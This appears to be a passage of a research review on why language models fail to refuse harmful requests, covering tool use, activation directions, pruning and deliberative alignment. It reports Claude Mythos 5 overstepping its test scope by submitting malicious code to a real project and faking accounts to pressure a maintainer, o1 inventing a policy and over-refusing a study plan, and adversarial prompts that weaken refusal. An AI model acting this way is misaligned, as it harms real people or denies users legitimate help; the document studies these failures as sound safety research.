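
### A weaker refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues also examined whether tools weaken the internal signal associated with refusing. They extracted a refusal direction from each model's activations on harmful and harmless chat prompts, then scored each prompt by how far its activation lay along that direction just before the answer began. Harmful requests scored lower with tools than in chat in four of the five models, while the fifth, Llama, showed no significant change. In all five, a lower score predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86.

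If the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. The researchers replaced each tool prompt's score with the score from the matching chat prompt, a technique called *activation patching*, and let the model continue. Without patching, Qwen made an unsafe call on about 150 of 300 harmful tool prompts. Patching prevented about 36 of these, mostly because the model made no call. Of the calls it still made with patching, 89% were unsafe.

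The share of unsafe calls prevented was similarly low in Llama (13%), Mistral (20%) and Command R (34%). In Gemma it was 90%, almost entirely because the model stopped calling tools. However, only 13% of Gemma's prompts had originally led to an unsafe call. The direction therefore seems to affect whether a model calls a tool much more than which call it makes.

This is a limited test because the directions are imperfect measures of refusal. Removing a refusal direction should make a model refuse less in chat. It did in Command R, Mistral and Llama, but refusals rose from 78% to 94% in Qwen and also rose in Gemma. The method contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it may mix the harmfulness of a request with the tendency to refuse it, although other work has found that the two can be separated. Patching with a better direction might prevent more unsafe calls. Llama's result is especially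 uncertain because its unsafe rate before patching was 61% in this experiment and 29% in the main one.

Pushing the activations further along the direction reduced unsafe calls more, but it also reduced legitimate tool use. At the strongest setting that left its output coherent, Qwen made unsafe calls on 24% of harmful prompts, down from 54%, and used tools on 48% of harmless prompts, down from 66%.

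### Training on written refusals

*Before Retrieval Begins* (October 2026) uses training to study the link between written refusals and tool use. Its tool only fetches a web page, which is milder than changing a grade or making a payment. Seven open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, received 296 harmful requests, each with a web address to draw on. They called the tool for 8% to 90% of these requests, compared with 95% to 100% when asked to summarise the same page.

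On harmful requests, 33.6% of the calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. The model had not yet seen the page, so the tool's output cannot have prompted the refusal. This makes the exploratory explanation less convincing here than in *Mind the GAP*.

Fetching a public page does little harm by itself, so the study also judged the answers that followed. On average across the models, 74.5% of the answers after a call were harmful. Answers could also be harmful without a call. Mistral-7B made no call in 273 cases, and in 64.5% of those it gave a harmful answer from what it had learned in training.

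The study also varied the parts of 147 requests to see what kept the models from calling the tool. Replacing the requested action (such as "explain how to produce") with a neutral one raised the rate of calls by 19 percentage points on average, while replacing the harmful topic raised it by only 8 points. The models' decisions therefore depended partly on what the user wanted to do, not only on alarming subject matter.

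In the training pilot, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the small set of stock refusals and ordinary answers described earlier, none of which involved a tool. If this training changed only how a model words its replies, its tool use should have stayed much the same.

| Model | Calls on harmful requests, before and after | Calls on harmless requests, after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9%, 28.4% | 95.9% |
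| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5%, 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3%, 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2%, 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3%, 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8%, 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6%, 99.0% | 100% |

The refusals carried over well in the first three models, which still used the tool for nearly all harmless requests. Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious about both harmful and harmless requests. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool altogether, and Qwen began to output repeated tool-call tokens. The researchers used one recipe and one random seed for every model, so other settings might have changed any of these results.

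Even when a model refuses to make a harmful tool call, the refusal does not show that training changed more than the first few tokens. A reply cannot begin with both "I" and the marker for a tool call, so training a model to begin with "I'm sorry" on harmful requests also lowers the probability of an immediate call. In the same way, "I" competes with the letters in a multiple-choice answer. The pilot did not test this explanation. If it is right, the first token matters for tool calls too, and training on refusal openings can give some protection as long as the format permits a refusal.

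### Whether the tools themselves are responsible

The comparison in *Behavior Beyond Text* has a flaw, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. They reworded the tool-condition prompts to name particular tools, while the chat prompts mentioned none, so some of the divergence might come from the wording. *Mind the GAP* offers some reassurance. It used two versions of each request, one that named the tools and one that gave only the goal, and the results for the two differed significantly only for GPT-5.2, by about 10 percentage points.

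*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test, which keeps the harmful request fixed and changes only what surrounds it. The test covered eight open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. In one condition, the prompt showed the model the relevant tools but told it to answer in prose. In another, the prompt told the model to use the tools to carry out the request. The table gives refusal rates for four of the models.

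| Model | Chat | Tools visible, told to write prose | Told to call a tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |

Refusals fell in all eight models when the tools were merely visible, and again when the prompt asked for a tool call. Describing the model as an agent without showing it any tools had small and inconsistent effects. Like the instruction to reply with one letter, an order to call a tool rules out a refusal as an acceptable answer. But that cannot explain the first drop, which happened under an instruction to write prose. Scoring might explain part of it, since a judge assessed the chat replies while software searched the tool runs for the harmful call.

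Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, also gave two models identical prompts with and without tools, in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios. The models never broke the rules in text, but with tools they broke them in up to 85% of cases.

Models may refuse less when they have tools partly because of how the prompt describes those tools. Developers normally describe them in a *schema*, a nested, machine-readable list of names, arguments and data types. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat and 3% as an agent with tools. They also measured how well the model's refusal direction from chat separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The AUROC was 0.927 in chat and 0.740 with schemas. It recovered to 0.885 when they rewrote the schemas as plain text with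 the same information, but only to 0.776 when they kept the schema format and replaced its words with nonsense. It was 0.916 for a chat prompt padded to the same length, so prompt length was not the main problem.

The plain-text version also helped when Pan and colleagues had four models judge each request before acting on it. On average, the models refused 45.0% of harmful requests when the judging step used schemas and 70.6% when it used plain text. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use may have made the schema format a cue to act. If so, the format of the prompt can weaken refusal before the format of the answer has any effect.

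Many of the models in these experiments are small, and larger ones may behave better. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that accept images, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, both since superseded. Each harmful request came with a picture, and in one condition the models could use tools such as zoom before answering. With tools, every model failed to refuse a larger share of the harmful requests. The increase was 2.3 percentage points in GPT-5.4, 4.7 in Opus 4.7 and 12.6 in GLM-5V-Turbo. The average increase across the five commercial models was about 4 points, whether the prompt was minimal or detailed.

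The final answer in this experiment was prose, so the models could refuse at the end as they would in chat. A fake zoom tool that returned the original picture led to almost the same failure rate as a real one (34.2% and 34.0%), so the content of the tool results was not the main cause either. Takehi and colleagues suspect that the tool steps bury the original request, and repeating it just before the final answer reduced the failures. The effect of a few points in this experiment is much smaller than the gaps in Qwen or Llama-3.1-8B, but those gaps come from experiments that counted harmful tool calls, which Takehi and colleagues did not test. The evidence that leading commercial models also make such calls comes mainly from *Mind the GAP*.

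Training data may explain part of the problem. In May 2026 Anthropic examined why Claude 4 models had misbehaved in simulated agent tasks and concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Most of the relevant training data was ordinary chat without tool use. Anthropic was explaining misconduct by agents in general, and the same gap may or may not account for missing refusals. *Before Retrieval Begins* proposes to help test this by training matched models on written refusals, withheld tool calls, or both, and comparing their tool use.

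## Whether the model still recognises harm when it does not refuse

A model that helps the burglar may still recognise the harm in his request. "Recognise" can mean several things here, and researchers test them in different ways:

- Harm recognition is *readable* if a probe or an activation direction can detect in the model's activations that a request is harmful.
- It is *stated* if the model says that the request is harmful when someone asks.
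- It is *effective* if it changes what the model does.

A model's recognition of harm can be readable from its activations even if the model doesn't state it. If someone fine-tuned a model to call every request harmless, a probe might still detect that a request involves burglary, but the model would deny it. A model can also state that a request is harmful without this affecting its response. When asked in a separate conversation, it might say that a burglar's plan is a crime against his neighbour, yet choose the same tool for him as for a homeowner who has locked himself out.

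Testing for effective recognition requires an intervention. If $h$ is the model's activation, $v$ a harmfulness direction and $\alpha$ the strength of the steering, a researcher can measure

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid h + \alpha v) - P(\text{refuse} \mid h)$$

A large difference means that the signal affects refusal.

### Separating harm from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by examining the model's mistakes. Researchers had previously treated a model's refusal direction as a measure of harmfulness too, since models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

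They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens that chat software adds to mark the end of the user's turn. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests without those template tokens, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* relies on a similar effect when it triggers a refusal by inserting the assistant header halfway through an answer.

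At both the end of the instruction and the end of the prompt, the researchers located one cluster of activations for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the requests the model had handled wrongly. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model had answered lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it had refused lay closer to the harmless one. At the end of the prompt, requests lay closer to the cluster that matched whether the model had refused or answered them. So the model could refuse a request it had registered as harmless, or answer one it had registered as harmful.

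The researchers computed the harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, it was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so steering alone could not show that the two have different functions.

To distinguish recognising harm from refusing, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, because the correct answer for a harmful request is a word that normally begins a compliant reply.

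| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness results are convincing because a direction that merely promoted refusal words could not have turned "No" into "Certainly" for the cake. The refusal results are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" for the cake as a sign that the model's judgement had not changed, but the refusal direction also produced "No" for the bomb, where it was wrong. The direction may promote the word "No" whatever the request, and the cake result would then be weak evidence about the model's judgement. Swapping the two words, so that "No" means harmful, would help to settle this.

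A reader of the team's online summary raised the related objection that answering "No" to a question differs from declining to answer it. The team agreed that the direction may work in a shallow way, by directly eliciting refusal words, and left open whether models represent the idea of declining at all.

Successful adversarial prompts generally lowered the refusal signal, but for some of them the harm signal stayed high. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues used this signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based prompts that had got past Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, correctly classified 17.8%.

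### Recognition while the answer is under way

These readings all come from before the answer begins. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, also looked for harm recognition during the answer, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer and computed

$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}$$

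where the three averages are over harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals.

In Llama, adversarial prompts that gave the model a persona lowered the refusal signal at the end of the prompt but left the harm signal high. Rewording the request lowered the harm signal but left the refusal signal high, and disguising the request as code lowered both. Once the model was answering, the harm signal was strong for the persona and reworded prompts and moderate for the code prompts. Chua and colleagues conclude that a model recognises harmful content while generating it, even if it did not recognise the harm in the request.

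This is evidence only of readable recognition, and it has a simpler explanation. Once the model has written part of a harmful answer, the text contains harmful subject matter, which a direction learned from harmful and harmless answers would pick up. The refusal signal is puzzling too. It was also strong during the answers to the persona and reworded prompts, even though the model was complying. Chua and colleagues think the signal came too late to stop the model from complying. It may also be a poor measure of refusal at that stage.

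Their training method, HARC, tries to make recognition effective. For each harmful prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities of the model's activations to the harmfulness and refusal directions, each read at its own position. The loss is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is a target level. Suppose $m$ is 0.3 and the burglar's request scores 0.4 for harm but 0.1 for refusal. The harm term is then 0 and the refusal term 0.2, so training strengthens only the refusal signal. On harmless prompts, the loss penalises both signals whenever they are positive. A matching pair of losses applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer.

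HARC cut the average attack success rate by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen, and the models refused slightly fewer harmless requests. But the formula doesn't make one signal depend on the other, since raising each separately would satisfy it. Chua and colleagues describe the coupling as indirect, though they found that the two directions became more alike in the layers they trained. The full method also trains on ordinary refusals such as "I'm sorry", so the drop in attack success can't be attributed to the coupling alone.

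### Recognising harm and producing it

Activation directions are one way to study recognition. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, instead removed individual weights from a model and checked which abilities survived. They gave each weight $W$ the score

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{prompt})$$

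To a first approximation, setting a weight to zero changes the loss by $-I(W)$, so removing a weight with a negative score makes the harmful answer less likely. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

Removing only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers had prefilled the start of a compliant answer. When they also disabled refusal, the models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text. Removing weights identified from malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The models mostly kept their general abilities, but they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice.

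The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks. This ability therefore does not seem to depend on the weights that are critical for producing harmful answers. The pruning had not erased the knowledge behind those answers either, since fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the answers.

The separation was clearer in safety-trained models than in their pretrained versions, which is some evidence that safety training changes more than how refusals begin. In Olmo-3-7B, the separation grew during training, especially preference training. When the researchers disabled refusal in the version that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, the separation largely disappeared.

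In the burglar example, the worry is the opposite, that a model recognises the harm and answers anyway. The pruning experiment makes this more plausible by showing that recognising harm and producing harmful answers depend on partly different weights, but it does not measure how often recognition influences an answer. The scores also came from written harmful answers. A model can output "B" without writing any harmful prose, so removing these weights might not affect which letter it chooses.

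### When the harm signal itself falls

Karne's September 2026 study is evidence against the view that models which answer harmful requests usually recognise the harm and lack only a way to act on it. The study used 647 harmful requests, each in three versions that differed in how directly they stated the aim. Language-model judges checked that the intent stayed the same, and human annotators confirmed this on a sample. Karne then read the harmfulness direction in Gemma-4-31B at the end of each instruction, following Zhao and colleagues.

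Readings are given in standard deviations, calculated over ordinary harmless requests. Harmful requests that Gemma answered averaged between +1.2 and +1.5, depending on the version, and those it refused averaged between +3.1 and +4.9. One in ten harmless requests scored above +1.1, and one in a hundred above +2.1. The harmful requests that Gemma answered therefore looked only a little more harmful, on average, than many harmless ones.

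Some requests also moved between the two groups when they were reworded. Gemma refused 344 requests in their bluntest version but answered them in a softer one, and their harm reading fell by 3.8 standard deviations on average. Two independent graders judged the answers against the original request, and both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344, so the softer wording did not make most of these requests safe to answer.

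Lowering the threshold would not fix a detector based on this signal. Even at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless requests, the detector would miss half of the harmful requests that the model answered in the most indirect version, compared with 14% of those it refused.

The harmfulness direction may partly measure blunt language, in which case the model could register more harm than the reading suggests. Karne's experiment on Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, supports part of this concern. Karne calculated the average change in the classifier's activations from the indirect to the blunt version of a request, then added it to the activations for indirect requests that Gemma had answered. With the text unchanged, Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of these requests as unsafe, up from 26%.

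The share still rose to 85% when the harm component was removed from this change, although the classifier's harm reading barely moved. A change computed only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. The classifier's verdict therefore depended heavily on directness. Karne cautions that information about harm may lie elsewhere in the activations. The readings of a model's own refusals and answers come only from Gemma.

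Some of the adversarial prompts used by Zhao and colleagues lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. Karne's results need not conflict with this, because Karne changed the wording of the request itself. Chua and colleagues saw both patterns in one model, where a persona left the harm signal in place and rewording lowered it. Whether the harm signal stays high when a model complies therefore depends on what made it comply.

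### Stated recognition without restraint

An incident in July 2026 is a clearer case of a model whose actions did not match its statements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs.

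In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted. During the attack, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated, so one explanation was that it did not recognise that it could hurt anyone.

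Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation in AISI's technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). During a long task, the model receives a summary of earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue the task from each edited summary, with simulated tools, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

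After about four additions, the model usually said that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking, and with all 16 additions it still attacked in every sample. It mostly stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in three of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition thus restrained the model far more than the facts did, even though the model could work out from those facts, when asked, that the attack was harmful.

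Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, did not attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested.

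These models may not have known the attack was harmful when they went ahead with it. The statements came from separate runs, and the question may have prompted an assessment the model never made during the task. In runs where models attacked, their reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. When Mythos 5 discussed whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for doubting it. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too.

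Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the invalid arguments they saw always supported continuing the task. They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and when it did not, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. Opus 5 tried in 1% of runs, and in the rest its reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. Recognising harm seems to have restrained Opus 5 much more than Mythos 5 in these scenarios, although Opus 5 more often suspected it was in an alignment test.

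The incident involved long tasks in which the models had plenty of room to reason and were not restricted to a letter or label, so an inability to write a refusal cannot explain it. The models also gave the safer response to a direct question and the harmful one over a long task, which is the opposite of the usual concern about short answers.

### Implications for fixed-format answers

For fixed formats, part of the answer comes from the design of most chat models, in which a token's activations depend only on the text up to that token. If the burglar explains his plan and then asks for a one-letter answer, the activations at the end of the explanation are the same as if he had gone on to ask an open question. Any harm the model registers by that point, it registers in both cases.

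A mask changes even less, because it acts on the probabilities after the network has computed them. With the same prompt, the activations that produce the first answer token are identical with and without the mask. So if a model refuses the burglar without the mask but names a tool with it, the mask cannot have stopped the model from recognising the harm before it answered.

An instruction such as "reply with one letter" is part of the prompt, so it can alter the activations that follow it. Epifantsev and colleagues found a weaker refusal signal in lettered questions, and Pan and colleagues found that tool schemas blurred the refusal signal. Both measured the signal along the refusal direction. That signal can weaken while the harm signal stays strong, so these results don't show whether the format also weakens harm recognition.

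The position of the format instruction could distort a direct measurement of the harm signal. The instruction in the burglar's lettered question ends with "and nothing else", which concerns the format and not the burglary. Of the positions Zhao and colleagues examined near the end of the prompt, only the last token of the instruction clearly grouped requests by harm. A direction learned from ordinary questions might therefore give too low a reading on the lettered one, even if the model represents the harm just as strongly. An experimenter could avoid this by putting the format instruction first and ending with the request.

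Zhao and colleagues' "Certainly" or "No" test is itself a fixed-format task, so it offers some direct evidence about whether a model will say that a request is harmful. Without steering, the model could give the right one-word judgement, but steering with the refusal direction turned a correct "Certainly" into "No". A tendency to refuse might therefore lead a model to label a harmful request as harmless, because "No" is also a word it uses to refuse. Using neutral labels, such as A and B, and repeating the question with their meanings swapped could reduce this risk.

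To find out whether recognition is effective, the experimenter could offer the burglar's four tools along with E for "I decline", and steer the model along the harmfulness direction. The change in the log-odds of declining is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{P(E \mid h + \alpha v)}{1 - P(E \mid h + \alpha v)} - \log\frac{P(E \mid h)}{1 - P(E \mid h)}$$

with probabilities taken over the five permitted letters. If steering raises E from 1% to 50%, $\Delta$ is about 4.6, and the harm signal clearly influences the letter. Suppose instead that $\Delta$ is close to zero, although the same steering makes the model refuse the open question. The harm signal would then lead to a refusal in prose but not to the letter E, and making the signal stronger would do little to stop the model naming a tool.

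## How models are trained to reason about safety rules before answering

A model may internally represent a burglar's request as harmful without this affecting which letter it picks as its answer. Having the model write down its judgement first might fix this, because the judgement would then be part of the text it uses to produce the answer. OpenAI began training its models this way in 2024, and other developers and university groups have since tried variations.

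### Why a model might need to write first

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's paper on the method, attributes many safety failures to two limits of earlier training. Models had to respond immediately, using a fixed amount of computation however difficult the request. They also had to infer the safety rules from labelled examples, without seeing the rules themselves.

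Without written reasoning, a model's number of layers limits how many sequential steps of computation it can do before it starts to answer. A network with 40 layers can process a request through at most 40 successive layers before it produces the first token of the answer. If it writes 500 tokens of reasoning first, each token goes back in as input, and the chain can be up to 501 × 40, or about 20,000, layers long.

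Forty layers are still enough for many judgements. The probes that Howard and colleagues trained predicted refusals almost perfectly from activations at the end of the prompt. We expect written reasoning to help most when the judgement takes several steps, such as when the harm emerges only from combining details in a long message. It should help less when a burglar states his plan openly.

A model trained without the written rules has to infer them from examples. It might see one example in which the assistant refuses to explain how to open a neighbour's door and another in which it explains how locks work. Many rules fit both examples, including a useless one that refuses any request containing the word "neighbour". A model that has learned the written rule doesn't have to guess which difference between the examples matters.

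### Deliberative alignment step by step

In deliberative alignment, OpenAI trains a model to recall its written safety rules and reason over them before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company's announcement of the method, describes these steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It takes a set of prompts sorted by safety category and adds the rules for each prompt's category to the system prompt. The model writes reasoning that refers to the rules, and then an answer.
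3. A judge model that can see the rules scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI removes the rules from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer.
5. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the judge uses the rules to score new responses.

Let $s_c$ be the rules for category $c$, $x$ the request, $r$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer. The model generates $r$ and $y$ from $x$ and $s_c$ together, but fine-tuning minimises

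$$-\log p_\theta(r, y \mid x) = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x, r)$$

in which $s_c$ no longer appears. If the reasoning cites a rule against helping with burglary, the model can reproduce it only by learning the rule. Researchers call this technique *context distillation*.

The two terms on the right also suggest why this training might go deeper than ordinary refusal training. Once the reasoning has ended with "I must refuse", "I'm sorry" is easy to predict, so its tokens produce small gradients. Most of the learning signal should therefore come from the reasoning, where the model works out whether to refuse.

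Earlier methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI also started from written principles, but used them only to decide which answers to reward, so the model never learned from the text of the principles. Deliberative alignment needs no human-written reasoning or answers, since the model and the judge produce all the training data.

Researchers disagree about whether a model benefits from memorising safety rules. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that putting them directly into the training data did not help, and proposes that the model look up external guidelines as it reasons.

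OpenAI illustrates the result with its o1 model's response to a request written in ROT13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The user asks for an untraceable way to pay for an adult website so that the police can't find him, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the text letter by letter and identifies the user's aim of avoiding the police. It then recalls the policy on facilitating wrongdoing, identifies the code as an attempt to get round that policy, and decides to refuse. The user sees only "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that."

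The example fits the argument about computation, because decoding a message letter by letter is easier when the steps are written down. The final answer is still a stock refusal, so the reasoning changed what comes before the refusal's opening words but not the words themselves. The transcript also can't show that the reasoning caused the refusal, and there is evidence from other models that thinking rarely changes the decision.

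### Results on o1

OpenAI's o1 system card (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers without a reasoning trace. An automated grader judged the answers.

| Test | What the figures count | GPT-4o | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard harmful requests | safe answers | 99% | 100% |
| Harder harmful requests | safe answers | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations with real users | safe answers | 94.5% | 98% |
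| Harmless requests that sound alarming | requests answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Harmful requests with images | safe answers | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests with images | requests answered | 48% | 96% |

In the text tests, o1 was safer and also answered slightly more harmless requests, so a general increase in refusals can't explain its better safety scores. With images, it was slightly less safe but answered twice as many harmless requests.

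OpenAI also tested its models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of adversarial prompts. For each harmful request, the score counts only the 10% of adversarial techniques that work best against the model. OpenAI reports that o1 did much better than GPT-4o on this measure too. An outside test, *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), also found o1 relatively safe, though with some weaknesses.

A model that reasons about rules can invent one. When a user asked o1 for help with a study plan for an application to a Chinese university, the model's reasoning moved from admission essays to cheating and compared the task to "doping". It concluded that it should not write the plan and gave the user a stock apology. OpenAI ran a monitor over about 102,000 responses to synthetic prompts and found 91 in which the model had made up a policy and withheld information because of it. Such over-refusals were rare, but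 a model without written rules to recall is less likely to produce them.

The system card also reports results on BBQ, the fixed-format benchmark of social bias that Gringras used. Some BBQ questions can't be answered from the accompanying passage, so the correct choice is "unknown". GPT-4o chose correctly on 97% of these and o1 on 96%, but o1-preview, an earlier release that also reasons before answering, did so on only 63%. Although "unknown" is a correct answer here and not a refusal, the o1-preview result shows that a model can deliberate and still pick a definite answer when the format offers a more cautious one.

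None of these comparisons isolates the effect of deliberation, because o1 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. Guan and colleagues ran *ablations*, experiments that remove or change one part of a method to measure its contribution. They found that fine-tuning on reasoning gives the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning then refines the reasoning. These experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from reasoning before answering and how much from training on better data. To find out, an experimenter could train two models on the same requests and answers, including the reasoning for only one, and then test that model with its reasoning switched off.

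Varying how long o1 reasons gives a better clue, because the model and its training stay the same. *On deliberative alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that o1 did somewhat better with more reasoning. The essay calls the results excellent for the narrow goal of making a model follow a written policy. It also says the adversarial prompts in OpenAI's tests were essentially designed against models that don't deliberate, so the scores may overstate how well the method will work once attackers adapt.

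### Safety knowledge that refusal training leaves unused

OpenAI's argument assumes that models know more about safety than they use when they answer immediately. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*. They fine-tuned the base model on direct refusals and helpful answers. The training data included 800 harmful requests in the small version and 5,000 in the large one. The trained models handled ordinary harmful requests well, but four kinds of adversarial prompt often succeeded.

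The researchers then used *best-of-N sampling*, in which they had the model answer each prompt $N$ times and kept the safest answer. With 128 answers per prompt, the attack success rate on adversarial prompts fell by 60% on average, and to below 10% for two of the four kinds of prompt. Wang, Qin and colleagues conclude that the model has enough safety knowledge, but that refusal training doesn't get the model to use it consistently.

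Best-of-128 is a very forgiving test, however. If each answer is safe with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $N$ is safe is

$$1 - (1 - q)^N$$

For $q = 0.02$ and $N = 128$ this is about 92%, so a model that complies 98% of the time would appear to have an attack success rate of only 8%. Some of the safe answers may also be accidents, since even the untrained Llama base model in Qi and colleagues' experiment did not give harmful answers to every request. Running the same test on harmless requests would show whether the occasional refusals depend on the request being harmful.

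Wang, Qin and colleagues also looked at the model's activations. They frame the problem with a standard bound from machine learning, which they state informally:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$ are the model's error rates on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of request, $d$ measures how differently the model represents the two, and $\lambda$ is an error that training cannot remove. More training examples can reduce $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$. But in a plot of activations from layer 22, ordinary harmful requests were clearly separate from harmless ones, while adversarial requests were mixed in with the harmless ones, so $d$ remained large. The researchers attribute this to the direct refusals in the training data, which a model can learn to produce from superficial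 features of a request. Kim and Kim's experiment with the word "shoot" supports this explanation.

The plot also fits Karne's finding that indirect wording weakens a model's internal signal that a request is harmful. If that signal can't yet be detected when a disguised request ends, strengthening the link between recognizing harm and refusing won't help much. The model first has to work out what the user wants, which it may be able to do by writing out its reasoning before it answers.

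Wang, Qin and colleagues train models to do this with a procedure much like OpenAI's, but without the reinforcement learning. Their guidelines mostly describe how to reason and contain few rules about content. Under these guidelines, the model should take many steps, reflect on its progress, and score the safety of its reasoning from 0 to 1. One judge model checks that the reasoning follows the guidelines, and another checks that the answer is a refusal. The researchers then fine-tune on the examples with the guidelines removed. The resulting models resisted unfamiliar adversarial prompts much better than models trained on direct refusals.

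In early experiments, the model reflected and scored itself as instructed but still did not consistently refuse some adversarial requests. The researchers fixed this by requiring the final response to explicitly take the score into account. So a model can write a sound safety assessment and then give an answer that doesn't follow it, even when the answer is free prose and nothing prevents a refusal.

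### Unsafe answers that survive the training

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied what remains of a model's old behaviour after deliberative training. They fine-tuned six small chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on safety reasoning from seven "teacher" reasoning models. They then trained some of the small models further with reinforcement learning.

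The trained models learned to reason in the teachers' style but still produced unsafe answers, often after reasoning that looked competent. They were also inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had first received an unsafe answer received a safe one more than half the time.

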